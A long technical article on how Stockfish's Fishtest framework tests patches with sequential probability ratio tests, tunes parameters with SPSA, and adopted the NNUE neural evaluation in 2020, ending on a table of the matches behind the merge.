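Normalized Elo also helps developers compare sets of openings. The number of games a test needs depends on the ratio of the Elo gap between two engines to the noise, which normalized Elo measures. In *Opening testing suites efficiency* (2019), Van den Bergh warned that showing that a set of openings widens the gap or reduces the noise is not enough to show that it needs fewer games.

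### How the bounds have changed since 2013

Fishtest originally used bounds of −1.5 and 4.5 BayesElo points at the first stage and 0 and 6 at the second. At the 60% draw rate assumed at the time, one BayesElo point was worth about 0.64 Elo, so the first-stage bounds corresponded to about −1 and 2.9 Elo.

In the same thread as Laskos's simulation, Blass explained that the developers set the first lower bound below zero to give patches that helped mainly in long games a better chance of reaching the second stage. Zenmastur objected that a patch still had to pass the second test, so a lenient first one mostly wasted games. According to the formula for the chance of passing, a patch that gains nothing in short games passes the first stage 19% of the time with bounds of −1.5 and 4.5, compared with 5% when the lower bound is zero. The lower bound of −1.5 therefore gives a patch that helps only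 in long games a much better chance of advancing, but it also sends almost four times as many worthless patches to the second stage, where games take longer.

Fishtest later used bounds of 0 and 5 at both stages, according to lucasart, a participant in the forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (2020). The developers had loosened the first stage again by the time he wrote, and he complained that it filtered out almost nothing.

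The thread was about five recently merged patches that had all passed their tests but that the maintainer Joost VandeVondele removed on 31 January 2020. A regression test, in which the current version plays a long match against an older release, had shown a loss of strength. Another regression test without the five patches gave a neutral result. In his commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), VandeVondele announced stricter bounds as a consequence.

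| Period | First stage | Second stage | Scale | Patch with no gain passes both | Longest expected first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | −1.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 6 | BayesElo | 0.9% | 28,000 games |
| Later, before 2020 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | BayesElo | 0.25% | 41,000 games |
| After 2020 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | normalized | 0.24% | 116,000 games |
| Current | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | normalized | 0.06% | 262,000 games |

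The third row comes from the commit message *Capping stat bonus at 2000*, and the current bounds come from the Chessprogramming wiki. The last two columns follow from the formulas above. The "longest expected first stage" column gives the average length when the true gain is midway between the two bounds.

At a draw rate of 60%, one BayesElo point is worth about one normalized point, so the two scales can be roughly compared. The gap between the bounds has shrunk from 6 points to 2, which makes a test about nine times as long but lets Fishtest find much smaller improvements. A patch worth 1 Elo at both time controls now has about an 81% chance of passing both stages, up from about 10% under the original bounds. The Chessprogramming wiki recommends a gap of 10 Elo for ordinary engines and narrower gaps for the strongest, since large improvements become rare as an engine gets better.

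A patch from October 2025 shows how much computing this precision takes. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725* (2025), FauziAkram's change to one of the corrections Stockfish applies to its evaluation passed after 165,184 games at STC and 243,234 at LTC. The apparent gain was just over 1 Elo at each stage. The two tests took about 13,500 core-hours, or a year and a half on a single core.

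Patches that simplify the code have separate bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 at both stages. A simplification that doesn't change the engine's strength passes each stage about 90% of the time, and one that weakens the engine by 0.75 normalized Elo passes each stage about half the time. The developers accept these small losses in exchange for simpler code. Because these looser bounds can let through a patch that weakens the engine, it is a serious mistake to test a substantial change against them, as happened with the patch that the maintainers removed in May 2026.

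### How many worthless patches get through

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 patches, of which 950 have a gain exactly at the lower bound and 50 exactly at the upper bound. A single test with 5% error rates would pass 47.5 of the first group and 47.5 of the second, so half of the accepted patches would be worthless. With two independent stages, the expected numbers are

950 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2

50 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 45

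and only about 5% of the accepted patches are worthless.

The second stage also takes fairly little computing time, because only 95 of the 1,000 patches reach it. With the test lengths from the first example, the first stage uses about 650,000 core-hours and the second about 370,000, while testing all 1,000 patches at LTC would use 3.9 million. The two-stage procedure still uses about 22,000 core-hours for each patch it accepts, or two and a half years on one core, and about four fifths of that time goes to patches that fail.

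In the discussion of the five reverts, Van den Bergh said an earlier measurement had found that the gains of submitted patches were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1 Elo. About 159 of 1,000 such patches would improve Stockfish. If both stages used bounds of 0 and 2 Elo, about 18 of the 1,000 would pass, with an average true gain of 1.2 Elo, and fewer than 1% of those that passed would weaken the engine.

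This result is better than the one in the first calculation because most bad patches lie well below the lower bound, where the chance of passing falls steeply. But the test also rejects about nine out of ten real improvements, most of them worth only a fraction of an Elo point. It is unclear how far these figures apply today, because Van den Bergh gave no details of the measurement and contributors may now submit a different mixture of patches.

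Repeated attempts increase the number of worthless ideas that get accepted. If an author tries five variants of a worthless idea, the most the project allows, the chance that at least one passes both stages is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^5, or 1.2%, instead of 0.25%. If all 950 worthless ideas got five attempts, about 12 would pass instead of 2. Nearly all of the 50 good ideas would also pass with five attempts, so about a fifth of the accepted ideas would be worthless.

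Statisticians call this p-hacking, and lucasart blamed it for the five patches that VandeVondele removed. Authors may do it without bad intent, because trying several values of a parameter is a sensible way to look for a good one. The current bounds reduce the danger, because a patch with no gain passes both stages only 0.06% of the time, and five attempts raise that to about 0.3%.

The simple calculation can be wrong for two further reasons. The chances of passing multiply only if the patch has the same true gain at both time controls, and a patch that helps in short games may do harm in longer ones. The calculation also assumes that gains add up, and Bruce Deberger, who started the thread about the reverts, wondered whether the five patches cast doubt on this. The individual tests cannot show whether the five patches interfered with each other or had passed by luck.

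### Why measured gains are too high

In August 2025 the maintainers merged a simplification by Shawn Xu that had passed its STC test in only 16,352 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) lists 4,336 wins and 4,090 losses, which corresponds to a gain of 5.2 Elo. A month later another of his simplifications passed with the same bounds after 211,200 games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1919* (2025), it won 54,887 games and lost 54,860, an apparent gain of 0.04 Elo. The first change is very unlikely to have been a hundred times as valuable as the second.

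The difference comes from the stopping rule. A test ends in a pass when the LLR reaches 2.94, so the score at that moment depends almost entirely on how many games it took to get there. In the example with bounds of 0 and 2 Elo and a standard deviation of 0.35, a patch that passes after N games always has an apparent gain of about

1 + 87,000/N Elo

A patch that passes after 20,000 games has a measured gain of 5.4 Elo, and one that passes after 200,000 games has a measured gain of 1.4 Elo. Every patch that passes has a measured gain of at least 1 Elo, even if its true gain is zero.

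Some patches get lucky results early and pass quickly with an inflated score, while others with the same true gain get unlucky results and fail. Under the random-walk approximation, a patch worth exactly 1 Elo has an average apparent gain of 2.2 Elo when it passes and −0.2 when it fails. These average out to the true value, but the maintainers merge only the patches that pass, so the low scores never appear in the record of accepted patches.

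The size of the score does not help to identify worthless patches that passed by luck either. Their average apparent gain is 2.7 Elo, the same as for patches worth 2 Elo that pass. When a patch passes, the evidence favours H1 over H0 by 19 to 1 however long the test ran, so a quick pass is no better as evidence than a slow one.

For patches with the distribution that Van den Bergh reported, the apparent gain at the second stage would average about 2.4 Elo, twice the true average of 1.2. Adding up the gains in Stockfish's commit messages therefore overstates its progress, even if the patches do not interfere with each other.

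A new match with a number of games fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate of a patch's gain, if the maintainers do not use it to decide whether to merge the patch. Xu ran such a match for another of his patches. His commit message of 2 April 2025 reports a gain of 1.26 Elo at STC after 30,000 games, with an error of 2.0 either way, so the match could not show that the patch helped at that time control. Blass wanted to play 100,000 games at each time control for every accepted patch, because knowing how much Elo each one gained would help people think of better ones. Even then, the error at STC would be about 1.1 Elo either way, as large as the gain of a typical patch, and the games would take nearly 6,000 core-hours that Fishtest could otherwise use to test new ideas.

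## The kinds of small change, and how parameters are tuned

A patch can strengthen Stockfish by changing which lines it searches, how it scores positions or how fast it does either. Other patches add no strength but make the code shorter. Fishtest plays the same kind of games for all of them, but the developers require different evidence for each type of patch.

### Search rules and evaluation terms

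Stockfish searches less promising moves last and less deeply, a shortcut called late-move reduction. In December 2025 the maintainers merged a patch by Stefan Geschwentner that enlarges this reduction in positions where the engine predicts that every move will fall short. Stockfish has to examine all the moves in such a position to confirm the prediction, so it saves time by examining each one briefly. However, a brief search may miss a move that would have disproved the prediction. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) reports that the patch passed at the short time control after 141,120 games, with 36,860 wins and 36,390 losses, and at the long time control after 66,576 games, with 17,078 wins and 16,700 losses. The apparent gains are 1.2 and 2.0 Elo.

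The terms of the classical evaluation are gone, but Stockfish kept some hand-written adjustments to the network's score, including one that depended on the number of pawns on the board. In April 2023 a contributor tested a version without this pawn term. It won 10,234 games and lost 10,021 at STC, and won 24,686 and lost 24,547 at LTC, so Stockfish played at least about as well without the term. According to the commit message, which Stockfish's guide for authors uses as a model, developers had only recently put the term back into the code.

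### What a speedup is worth

A pure speedup lets the engine reach the same decisions sooner. In November 2025 the contributor Viren6 sped up the code that tracks threats between pieces. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113* (2025) reports that the average speed over 50 runs on one machine rose from 985,641 to 1,038,567 positions a second, or 5.4%. The patch passed STC after only 23,168 games, with 6,132 wins and 5,845 losses.

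Stockfish's *Useful data* contains the project's measurements of how speed converts into Elo. At STC, advantages of 2, 4, 8 and 16% in speed brought 3.5, 9.0, 13.7 and 32.4 Elo, each with an error of about 3. At LTC, advantages of 4, 8 and 16% brought 4.7, 12.2 and 20.9 Elo. If one assumes that Elo rises with the logarithm of speed, the best fit to these points is

gain at STC = 210 × ln(new speed / old speed)

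gain at LTC = 143 × ln(new speed / old speed)

A 1% speedup is therefore worth 2.10 Elo at STC and 1.43 at LTC, which match the project's published values. The SPRT bounds at the time were −0.5 to 1.5 Elo at STC and 0.25 to 1.75 at LTC. A patch has an even chance of passing at the midpoint of the bounds, which was 0.5 Elo at STC and 1 Elo at LTC. Dividing each midpoint by the Elo value of a 1% speedup gives the guide's thresholds of 0.24% and 0.70%. The other chances of passing follow from the SPRT pass-probability formula.

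| Speedup | Gain at STC | Passes STC | Gain at LTC | Passes LTC | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.50 Elo | 50% | 0.34 Elo | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.05 Elo | 83% | 0.72 Elo | 25% | 21% |
| 0.7% | 1.47 Elo | 95% | 1.00 Elo | 50% | 47% |
| 1% | 2.10 Elo | 99% | 1.43 Elo | 84% | 84% |

These figures date from early 2020, before Stockfish had a neural network. The guide cites GitHub discussion 2593 as their source, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200307-0948* (2020) shows that the maintainers merged pull request 2571, numbered in the same sequence, on 7 March 2020.

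Newer measurements suggest that speed is now worth less. In an experiment with a development version from August 2023, switching off one of the network's optimisations made the engine 46% slower and lowered its rating by 68 Elo at LTC, with an error of 9.5. On a logarithmic curve, a 1% change in speed is then worth about 1.1 Elo instead of 1.43. In a tournament at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 per move, a 20% difference in time was worth 40.5 Elo to Stockfish 11 and 24.5 to Stockfish 15. A separate set of matches shows a much smaller decline, from 34 Elo for Stockfish 11 to 29 for Stockfish 17.1, but the Stockfish 11 figure has an error of 9 Elo.

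Tests of recent speedups suggest the same. The 2020 curve predicts a gain of 11 Elo for Viren6's patch, but the apparent gain was 4.3. In May 2026 another patch sped up the calculation of which squares the rooks and bishops attack. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260525-0920* (2026) reports a speedup of 3.1%, for which the curve predicts 6.4 Elo, but the game pairs show a gain of 3.4. Both gains are below the curve's predictions even though an SPRT tends to exaggerate the gains of patches that pass. Part of the gap may arise because the volunteers' machines don't always speed up as much as the developer's. A patch from January 2025 was 1.7% faster on one desktop processor, 1.0% faster on an older one and 0.7% faster on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2021* (2025)).

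If a 1% speedup is now worth about 1 Elo at both time controls, a speedup of roughly 0.5% at STC or 0.7% at LTC has an even chance of passing under the current bounds. This rough estimate fits the guide's advice that a speedup should be around 0.5% to be worth including. It also fits a September 2024 patch that made Stockfish 0.5% to 1% faster. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240909-1602* (2024), the patch passed the standard test at STC after 54,368 games, but at LTC its author used only the looser bounds for patches that don't have to add strength.

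### Why a simplification need not gain anything

Those looser bounds exist mainly for simplifications. In August 2025 Shawn Xu simplified Stockfish's rules for searching some late moves more deeply instead of less. At STC his version won 61,683 of 236,896 games and lost the same number. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1810* (2025) lists this as a pass, and the patch then passed at LTC too. Another of his simplifications passed STC in November 2025 with 71,575 wins and 71,611 losses, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2043* (2025).

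A rule may be useless because it entered the code by luck or because a later patch does the same job better. Such a rule still takes time to compute and makes the code harder to understand and change. Removing it gains almost nothing, so the removal would almost never pass under the standard bounds. Under the looser bounds, it passes both stages about 81% of the time. Contributors can therefore propose removing any rule, and the rule stays only if Stockfish plays measurably worse without it.

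The same leniency allows some useful rules to be removed. An attempt to remove a rule worth 0.5 normalized Elo succeeds 46% of the time, compared with about 10% for a rule worth 1 and less than 0.1% for a rule worth 2. Removing twenty rules worth 0.5 each would weaken Stockfish by 10 normalized Elo, even though each removal had passed its tests.

Simplifications also use a lot of computing time. One that doesn't affect strength needs about 190,000 games on average to pass or fail at STC, more than a standard patch whose gain lies exactly on one of its test's bounds. The guide requires these tests even for removing a single line, if that changes how the engine plays. It also requires advance approval for other uses of the looser bounds, such as bug fixes, so that authors don't come to prefer them to the standard test.

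### Tuning many parameters at once

Many patches change only numbers. In Stockfish's 2025 search code, the engine corrects its evaluation of a position using its errors in similar positions, and weights four kinds of correction by 7,685, 7,495, 9,144 and 6,469. Nobody could derive these values from knowledge of chess. Developers could try new values one at a time, but each would need its own tests, and the best value of one weight may depend on the others.

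Fishtest tunes numerical parameters with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). *Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA* recommends the method for game programs because it needs no formula for how strength changes with each parameter. Stockfish used a related method before Fishtest existed, and Kiiski (2011), in *Stockfish's Tuning Method*, credited that method with a gain of 40 to 70 Elo.

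At each step the program flips a coin for every parameter. It builds one version of the engine in which each parameter moves up or down by a distance c, depending on the coin, and a second version in which each moves the opposite way. The two versions play a pair of games, and the program shifts every parameter slightly towards the winner:

new value = old value + r × c × δ × (wins − losses)

Here δ is +1 or −1, depending on the coin flip for that parameter. The wins and losses are the first version's, and r sets the size of the shift.

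Suppose one parameter is 100 with c = 10, another is 50 with c = 5, and r is 0.002. If the coin flips come out up for the first parameter and down for the second, the first version plays with 110 and 45 and the second version with 90 and 55. If the first version then wins one game and draws the other, the first parameter rises by 0.002 × 10 × 1 = 0.02, to 100.02, and the second parameter falls by 0.002 × 5 × 1 = 0.01, to 49.99.

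Both distances shrink during the run, so the parameters move quickly at first and settle later. After k steps,

c = c₀ / (1 + k)^γ

r = a / c², where a = a₀ / (A + 1 + k)^α

The constants α, γ and A control how fast the values shrink. The schedule depends on the length of the run, so authors can't change the number of games once the run has started.

A step needs two games whether the author tunes two parameters or two hundred. The obvious alternative, which varies each parameter separately, would need at least two games for each, or 400 for a single step with two hundred parameters. SPSA can use one result for all of them because the coins are independent. Let s₁ be the average advantage that comes from moving the first parameter up, s₂ the same for the second, and so on. For small changes, the expected result of a game pair is

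δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃ + …

The update for the first parameter multiplies this by δ₁, which gives s₁ + δ₁δ₂s₂ + δ₁δ₃s₃ and so on. The product of two different coin flips is +1 as often as −1, so over many steps the terms other than s₁ average out to zero. Each parameter therefore drifts in the direction that helps, even though no single game pair shows which parameter was responsible for the result.

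Luck in individual games is harder to average out. In the example, suppose changing the first parameter from 90 to 110 is worth 2 Elo. If c and r stayed constant, 100,000 game pairs would move the parameter about 23 points in the right direction, while luck would move it about 4 points either way. If the same change were worth only 0.2 Elo, the movement in the right direction would be about 2 points, less than the effect of luck. The guide therefore advises authors to choose c large enough for the two versions to differ measurably in strength.

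Each added parameter also moves randomly during tuning, and the resulting losses add up. The guide warns that tuning many values at once, such as a table with one number for each piece on each square, produces random change. Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of the number of parameters, but a run with more parameters may need more steps to produce a useful result.

The Fishtest developer ppigazzini, in *SPSA improvements [RFC]*, points out that SPSA finds a nearby improvement rather than the best possible setting. A run also doesn't show whether it has found an improvement, because its games are between two versions with shifted parameter values and include neither the final values nor the official version. The run produces a set of numbers either way, so the author has to test them as an ordinary patch.

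In the forum thread *Double levers*, Blass complained that he had seen only failed tests of values from SPSA. Another participant replied that the method probably worked but was easy to set up badly. Successful runs also take a lot of computation. For a tune from June 2024, Next Chess Move's *VVLTC search tune* lists 199,000 games of tuning followed by two SPRTs of 83,494 and 151,056 games, all at a very slow time control. The apparent gain was 1.4 Elo in the first SPRT and 1.2 in the second.

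### Patches that help only in fast or slow games

One tune failed clearly in fast games but succeeded clearly as the games became slower. A contributor called candirufish tuned the search over 150,000 games, and the new values let Stockfish search much more deeply along moves that seemed far better than their alternatives. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022) lists the results.

| Time control | Games | Wins | Losses | Apparent gain |
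|---|---|---|---|---|
| STC | 4,968 | 1,194 | 1,398 | −14 Elo |
| LTC | 30,000 | 7,966 | 7,676 | +3.4 Elo |
| Very long | 4,400 | 1,326 | 1,127 | +16 Elo |

The first and last figures come from SPRTs that ended early, so they probably exaggerate the contrast. But the match at long time control had a fixed length, and its error was 1.8 Elo. A likely explanation is that the deeper lines take time away from all the other moves, and only a slow search has enough time for both.

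In August 2025, by contrast, Stockfish merged a patch by Geschwentner that made the size of its reductions depend on the logarithm of the search depth, with weights tuned by SPSA (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250816-0951* (2025)). Eight days later he removed the new terms because a regression test at a very slow time control had shown a loss. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025), he notes that he had tuned them at a short time control. The removal passed two slow tests of about 54,000 games each, with apparent gains of 1.9 and 2.1 Elo. Both were standard tests that required a gain, so they are good evidence that the terms had done harm in slow games.

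The developers now mark such parameters in the code with an asterisk and the word "Scaler". They explain in a comment that the values suit games of 180 seconds plus 1.8 per move or longer, and that anyone who changes them must test at those speeds. This takes a lot of computing time. A tune from January 2024 used 152,000 games at 180 seconds plus 1.8 (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1149* (2024)). At about nine minutes per game, that is 22,800 core-hours, or 2.6 years on a single core, before the confirming tests began. But slow games have one advantage for tuning. According to ppigazzini, they are drawn so often that one version wins a pair only if its random changes point roughly in the right direction, so each decisive result carries more information.

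The maintainers accept some loss in fast games in return for gains in slow ones. A tune by FauziAkram in May 2026 passed two very slow tests but lost 1.5 Elo at STC, with an error margin of 1.5 Elo (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026)). This trade makes sense if strength in slow games matters most. In the main engine tournaments, an engine may examine up to 500 billion positions in a game, thousands of times as many as at LTC. Even with the slowest tests on Fishtest, the maintainers therefore have to assume that a gain will persist at far greater depth.

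For Stockfish as a whole, the assumption has held up well over the range the project has measured. In matches of 40,000 games, Stockfish 8 beat Stockfish 7 by 96 Elo at STC and 100 at LTC. Stockfish 9 gained another 58 and 69, and Stockfish 10 another 71 and 66. More recently, the project estimated that Stockfish 14 needs 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well at STC, and 16 times as much at LTC. The LTC figure is an extrapolation, because the published LTC matches gave Stockfish 14 at most 8 times as much time, and Stockfish 17 still led by 46 Elo with one set of openings.

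### Patches that depend on each other

A term's value also depends on the rest of the code. In August 2025 Michael Chaly restored a rule that had recently been removed as a simplification. The rule enlarges the reduction in positions where the engine expects one move to be good enough that it can stop searching the others, but has no such move stored from an earlier search. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250804-1258* (2025), the restored version won 49,367 games and lost 48,824 at STC, an apparent gain of 1.0 Elo, or 1.9 normalized Elo. If the rule had been worth that much when it was removed, the removal would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing both stages. The test results are consistent with the rule's true value being smaller, or with patches merged in the meantime having made it more useful.

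Tunes are especially likely to interfere with each other because they change many of the same numbers. In early 2024 two search tunes were ready at about the same time. One had beaten the official version in 26,136 very slow games, with an apparent gain of 3.4 Elo. Its author then tested it against the other tune, and it passed again after 52,968 games, with an apparent gain of 2.1 Elo (Next Chess Move's *VVLTC search tune*). Muzhen Gaming took the same precaution in January 2025, testing a tune against another pending patch (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2036* (2025)).

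One removal can also make another possible. In May 2026 Nurnberg deleted a simple evaluation function that Stockfish no longer needed once a second, smaller network had been removed (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944* (2026)). Dependencies like these make it hard to assign a lasting value to any single rule. The project's collection of data links to a spreadsheet that estimates how much Elo each feature contributes, with a warning that the estimates may be out of date.

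## How neural evaluation works and how it reached Stockfish

Most of the features in that spreadsheet were terms of the classical evaluation. On 6 August 2020 the maintainers merged a patch that could replace all these terms with a neural network of about 10.5 million weights, none of them set by hand. The network is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which is fast enough to work inside an ordinary alpha-beta search. The patch changed only the score that the search received at the end of each branch.

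### From a position to a score

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the totals to the next layer. Each input to Stockfish's first network is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the positions of a king and one other piece, such as "Is my king on e1 and my knight on g1?" The input is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

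The king can stand on 64 squares. Apart from the kings, there are ten types of piece, five for each side, and each can also stand on 64 squares. That makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 combinations, each with its own input. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* gives the number of inputs as 41,024, because the network has one extra, unused input for each king square. The unused inputs are left over from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board.

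The network has two such sets of inputs, one for each king, and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes them as the worldviews of the two kings. At most 30 inputs in each set are 1, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Pairing every piece with a king lets the network value the same piece differently depending on the king's square. A pawn on g2 can count for more when its king is behind it on g1 than when the king is on c1.

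| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights | Size of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, applied once for each king | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 | 16 bits |
| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 | 8 bits |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 bits |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 | 8 bits |

The first layer produces 256 totals for each king. The network joins the two lists, starting with the one for the side to move, so the score depends on whose turn it is. Among the resulting 512 numbers, it replaces negative ones with 0 and those above 127 with 127. After the second and third layers, it divides each total by 64 and applies the same limits. The last layer produces a single number, which Stockfish divides by 16 to get the evaluation.

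The limits let the value of one piece depend on the others. Without them, the whole network would amount to one weighted sum, in which a piece always adds the same amount for a given king square. Suppose two pieces each add 80 to one of the 256 totals, which otherwise stands at zero. Either piece alone brings it to 80, but both together bring it to the limit of 127 instead of 160, so the second piece adds only 47. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018), which introduced this type of network, gives the same reason for preferring it to a weighted sum: an arrangement of pieces may be an advantage in one situation and useless in another.

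The network uses whole numbers throughout because processors can do arithmetic on many small whole numbers at once. Yu Nasu designed his network for AVX2, an instruction set that handles sixteen 16-bit numbers or thirty-two 8-bit numbers in one step.

The network has no input for some facts about the position, such as whether a king may still castle. As cp4space points out, this does little harm, because the search follows the full rules and the network only has to give an approximate score. Stockfish also moves the network's score towards zero as the game approaches fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, when a player can claim a draw.

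### Updating the first layer instead of recomputing it

Each input of the first layer has its own list of 256 weights. Because an input is either 0 or 1, the layer needs no multiplication. It starts from a fixed list of 256 numbers, b, and adds the lists of all the inputs that are 1:

totals = b + sum of the weight lists of the active inputs

Even this would be wasteful in a search, where each position differs from the previous one by a single move. When White plays a knight from g1 to f3 with the king on e1, only two answers in White's set change. The input for "king on e1, knight on g1" switches off and the one for "king on e1, knight on f3" switches on. The new totals are therefore

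new totals = old totals − weights of the old input + weights of the new input

If one of the 256 totals is 52, and its weights for the knight are 14 on g1 and 23 on f3, moving the knight from g1 to f3 changes the total to 52 − 14 + 23 = 61. Two inputs also change in Black's set, because it records where White's knight stands. A capture also switches off the input for the captured piece in each set.

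| Way of computing the first layer for both kings | Operations |
|---|---|
| Multiply every input by its weights | about 21 million |
| Add the weight lists of 30 active inputs | 15,360 |
| Update after a capture | 1,536 |
| Update after a quiet move | 1,024 |

An update after a quiet move therefore needs only a fifteenth of the additions of a fresh computation. It also reads much less memory, which matters because the first layer's weights take up about 21 MB. The result is identical, since adding whole numbers leaves no rounding errors to build up over millions of moves.

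When a player moves their king, every input in that player's set changes, because each one includes the king's square. The engine then has to add up the lists of all the active inputs again, which takes more computation than the update after other moves. The opponent's set doesn't change unless the king captures something, because the enemy king is not one of the ten piece types.

The later layers can't use this shortcut, because a change in a few of the 512 numbers can alter every total that follows. They need 17,440 multiplications for each position, far more arithmetic than the update. Nasu therefore made them small and put nearly all the weights in the first layer, where a weight adds almost no computation unless its input changes.

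### Learning from the engine's own search

Training a network requires many positions, each paired with the score the network should give it. Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so the developers used scores from an engine's search. Hisayori Noda, who brought the network to Stockfish, published instructions for this at the end of May 2020, and Damir Desevac copied them to a German forum in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* (2020).

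In the first phase, Stockfish searches 10 million positions to a depth of eight plies with its classical evaluation and records the scores. A further million positions serve as a check. In the second phase, a training program starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the recorded scores and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. If the error also falls on the separate million positions, the network is learning something that applies beyond its training positions.

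The user can then repeat both phases with the new network in place of the classical evaluation. A score from an eight-ply search reflects threats that a quick look at the position would miss, and the network learns to approximate that score without searching. A search that uses the network can then produce better scores for the next round. Noda called this a kind of reinforcement learning. His example used a smaller network with separate inputs for the kings and the other pieces, and he estimated that the larger design could need 300 million positions per round.

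According to cp4space, producing the training data takes orders of magnitude more computation than training on it, because each score requires thousands of evaluations. Developers were still changing the training method after the merge. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200810-0529* (2020) describes a network by Sergio Vieri as the first trained on the search's score instead of the static score at the end of the search's preferred line. The network passed its tests at STC and LTC, with apparent gains of 3.4 and 2.0 Elo over the previous network.

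### From AlphaZero to a shogi program

By the end of 2017 chess programmers had good evidence that a learned evaluation could be better than a hand-written one. AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish that year. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, followed the same approach with networks that volunteers trained from millions of self-play games. Both programs choose which lines to explore by Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the search tree step by step towards the moves that look most promising so far.

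Such large networks do not suit Stockfish's search. Leela examined about 40,000 positions a second, according to cp4space, while Stockfish with its classical evaluation examined 100 million. A large network also runs best on a graphics card, which is efficient when it evaluates many positions together. An alpha-beta search often needs one position's score to determine whether to examine the next, so it can't easily evaluate positions in batches.

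Nasu wanted a network that an ordinary processor could evaluate one position at a time. He was working on shogi, where nearly all the leading programs already used learned evaluations that added up a weight for each arrangement of three pieces. Other researchers had proposed the idea in 2003, and it spread after Bonanza's author released the program's source code in 2009. Shogi programs could compute these sums quickly because, after each move, they replaced only the weights for arrangements that included the moved piece.

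Nasu describes his update as extending this method from a single number to a list of numbers. NNUE was therefore a fairly short step for shogi programmers, who already had millions of learned weights, programs for training them and incremental updates. Nasu added the layers that follow. He sized the layers so that his program would search about as many positions per second as it would with a three-piece evaluation.

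Nasu's paper, dated 28 April 2018, contains no experiments. He referred readers to the results of that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, where the first program with the new evaluation was due to play. He planned to release his code, built on YaneuraOu, an open-source shogi engine. In June 2019 YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. Noda put the network into Stockfish 10 the same year as a proof of concept. Strong shogi programs used a search based on Stockfish's, and he hoped to give something back.

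The chess network kept parts of the shogi design that made little sense on a chessboard. Besides keeping the unused inputs, it got Black's view of the board by rotating it 180 degrees instead of flipping it, according to a later version of the Chessprogramming wiki's article. The two are equivalent for a shogi board with the king in the central file, but in chess the rotation moves a black king on e8 to d1 instead of e1. It was unclear whether this weakened the engine.

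### The summer of 2020

Noda's port attracted little attention until Henk Drost, a participant in the computer chess forum TalkChess, asked Noda for a working version. Drost announced it on 31 May 2020 and invited others to train networks. That version was far from Stockfish's level.

The first volunteers had trouble training networks. In *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* (2020), the thread that Drost started, one participant shared about 100 million positions from Fishtest games, with scores and results, but the training program could not read them. A volunteer called ChickenLogic offered to write a converter but could not program or read Japanese. Another reported that a new network kept giving up its queen for a less valuable piece. Jörg Oster thought that searching every training position to the same depth was probably the worst method for Stockfish.

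By the middle of June someone had trained a network on Fishtest games, and the volunteers later found a way to train on almost any collection of games. Drost writes in *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020) that the best networks came close to Stockfish after three or four weeks of training. His own network of 27 June was 60 to 100 Elo weaker than Stockfish. Around 10 July Norman Schmidt, who wrote the engine Fire, fixed the compiled programs, and the same network became 30 Elo stronger than Stockfish. Drost gave no match scores, so these figures are rough, but they imply that faults in the surrounding program had weakened the engine by about 100 Elo.

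Vieri then joined in, and the networks improved quickly. The Stockfish team announced on 25 July that it would adopt NNUE. In a series of independent engine tests reported in *SPCC* (Pohl, 2020), Vieri's network of 28 July scored 81.3% in 7,000 games against seven engines. It was rated 61 Elo above the Stockfish development version of 17 July and 94 above Stockfish 11. The network of 24 July had been 18 Elo weaker.

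Not every test showed such a lead. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a 600-game Chess.com tournament between Leela, Stockfish with NNUE and Stockfish 11. Leela finished three points above an even score, the NNUE version exactly even and Stockfish 11 three below. Copeland calls the engines statistically almost indistinguishable. But each engine played about 400 games, enough for a lead of 90 Elo to stand out. The tournament may have used an earlier network, or its conditions may have produced so many draws that the gap shrank.

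### The matches behind the merge

Fishtest needed changes before it could test a network, because its workers had to obtain the weights as well as the code. Joost VandeVondele posted an update for the workers on 3 August. According to their identifiers, the two decisive tests were created the next morning, 16 minutes apart. In each, Stockfish with the network played Stockfish with the classical evaluation.

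| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Time per player | 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 20 seconds + 0.2 per move |
| Threads | 1 | 8 |
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins for the network | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Losses | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Draws | 27,264 | 24,567 |
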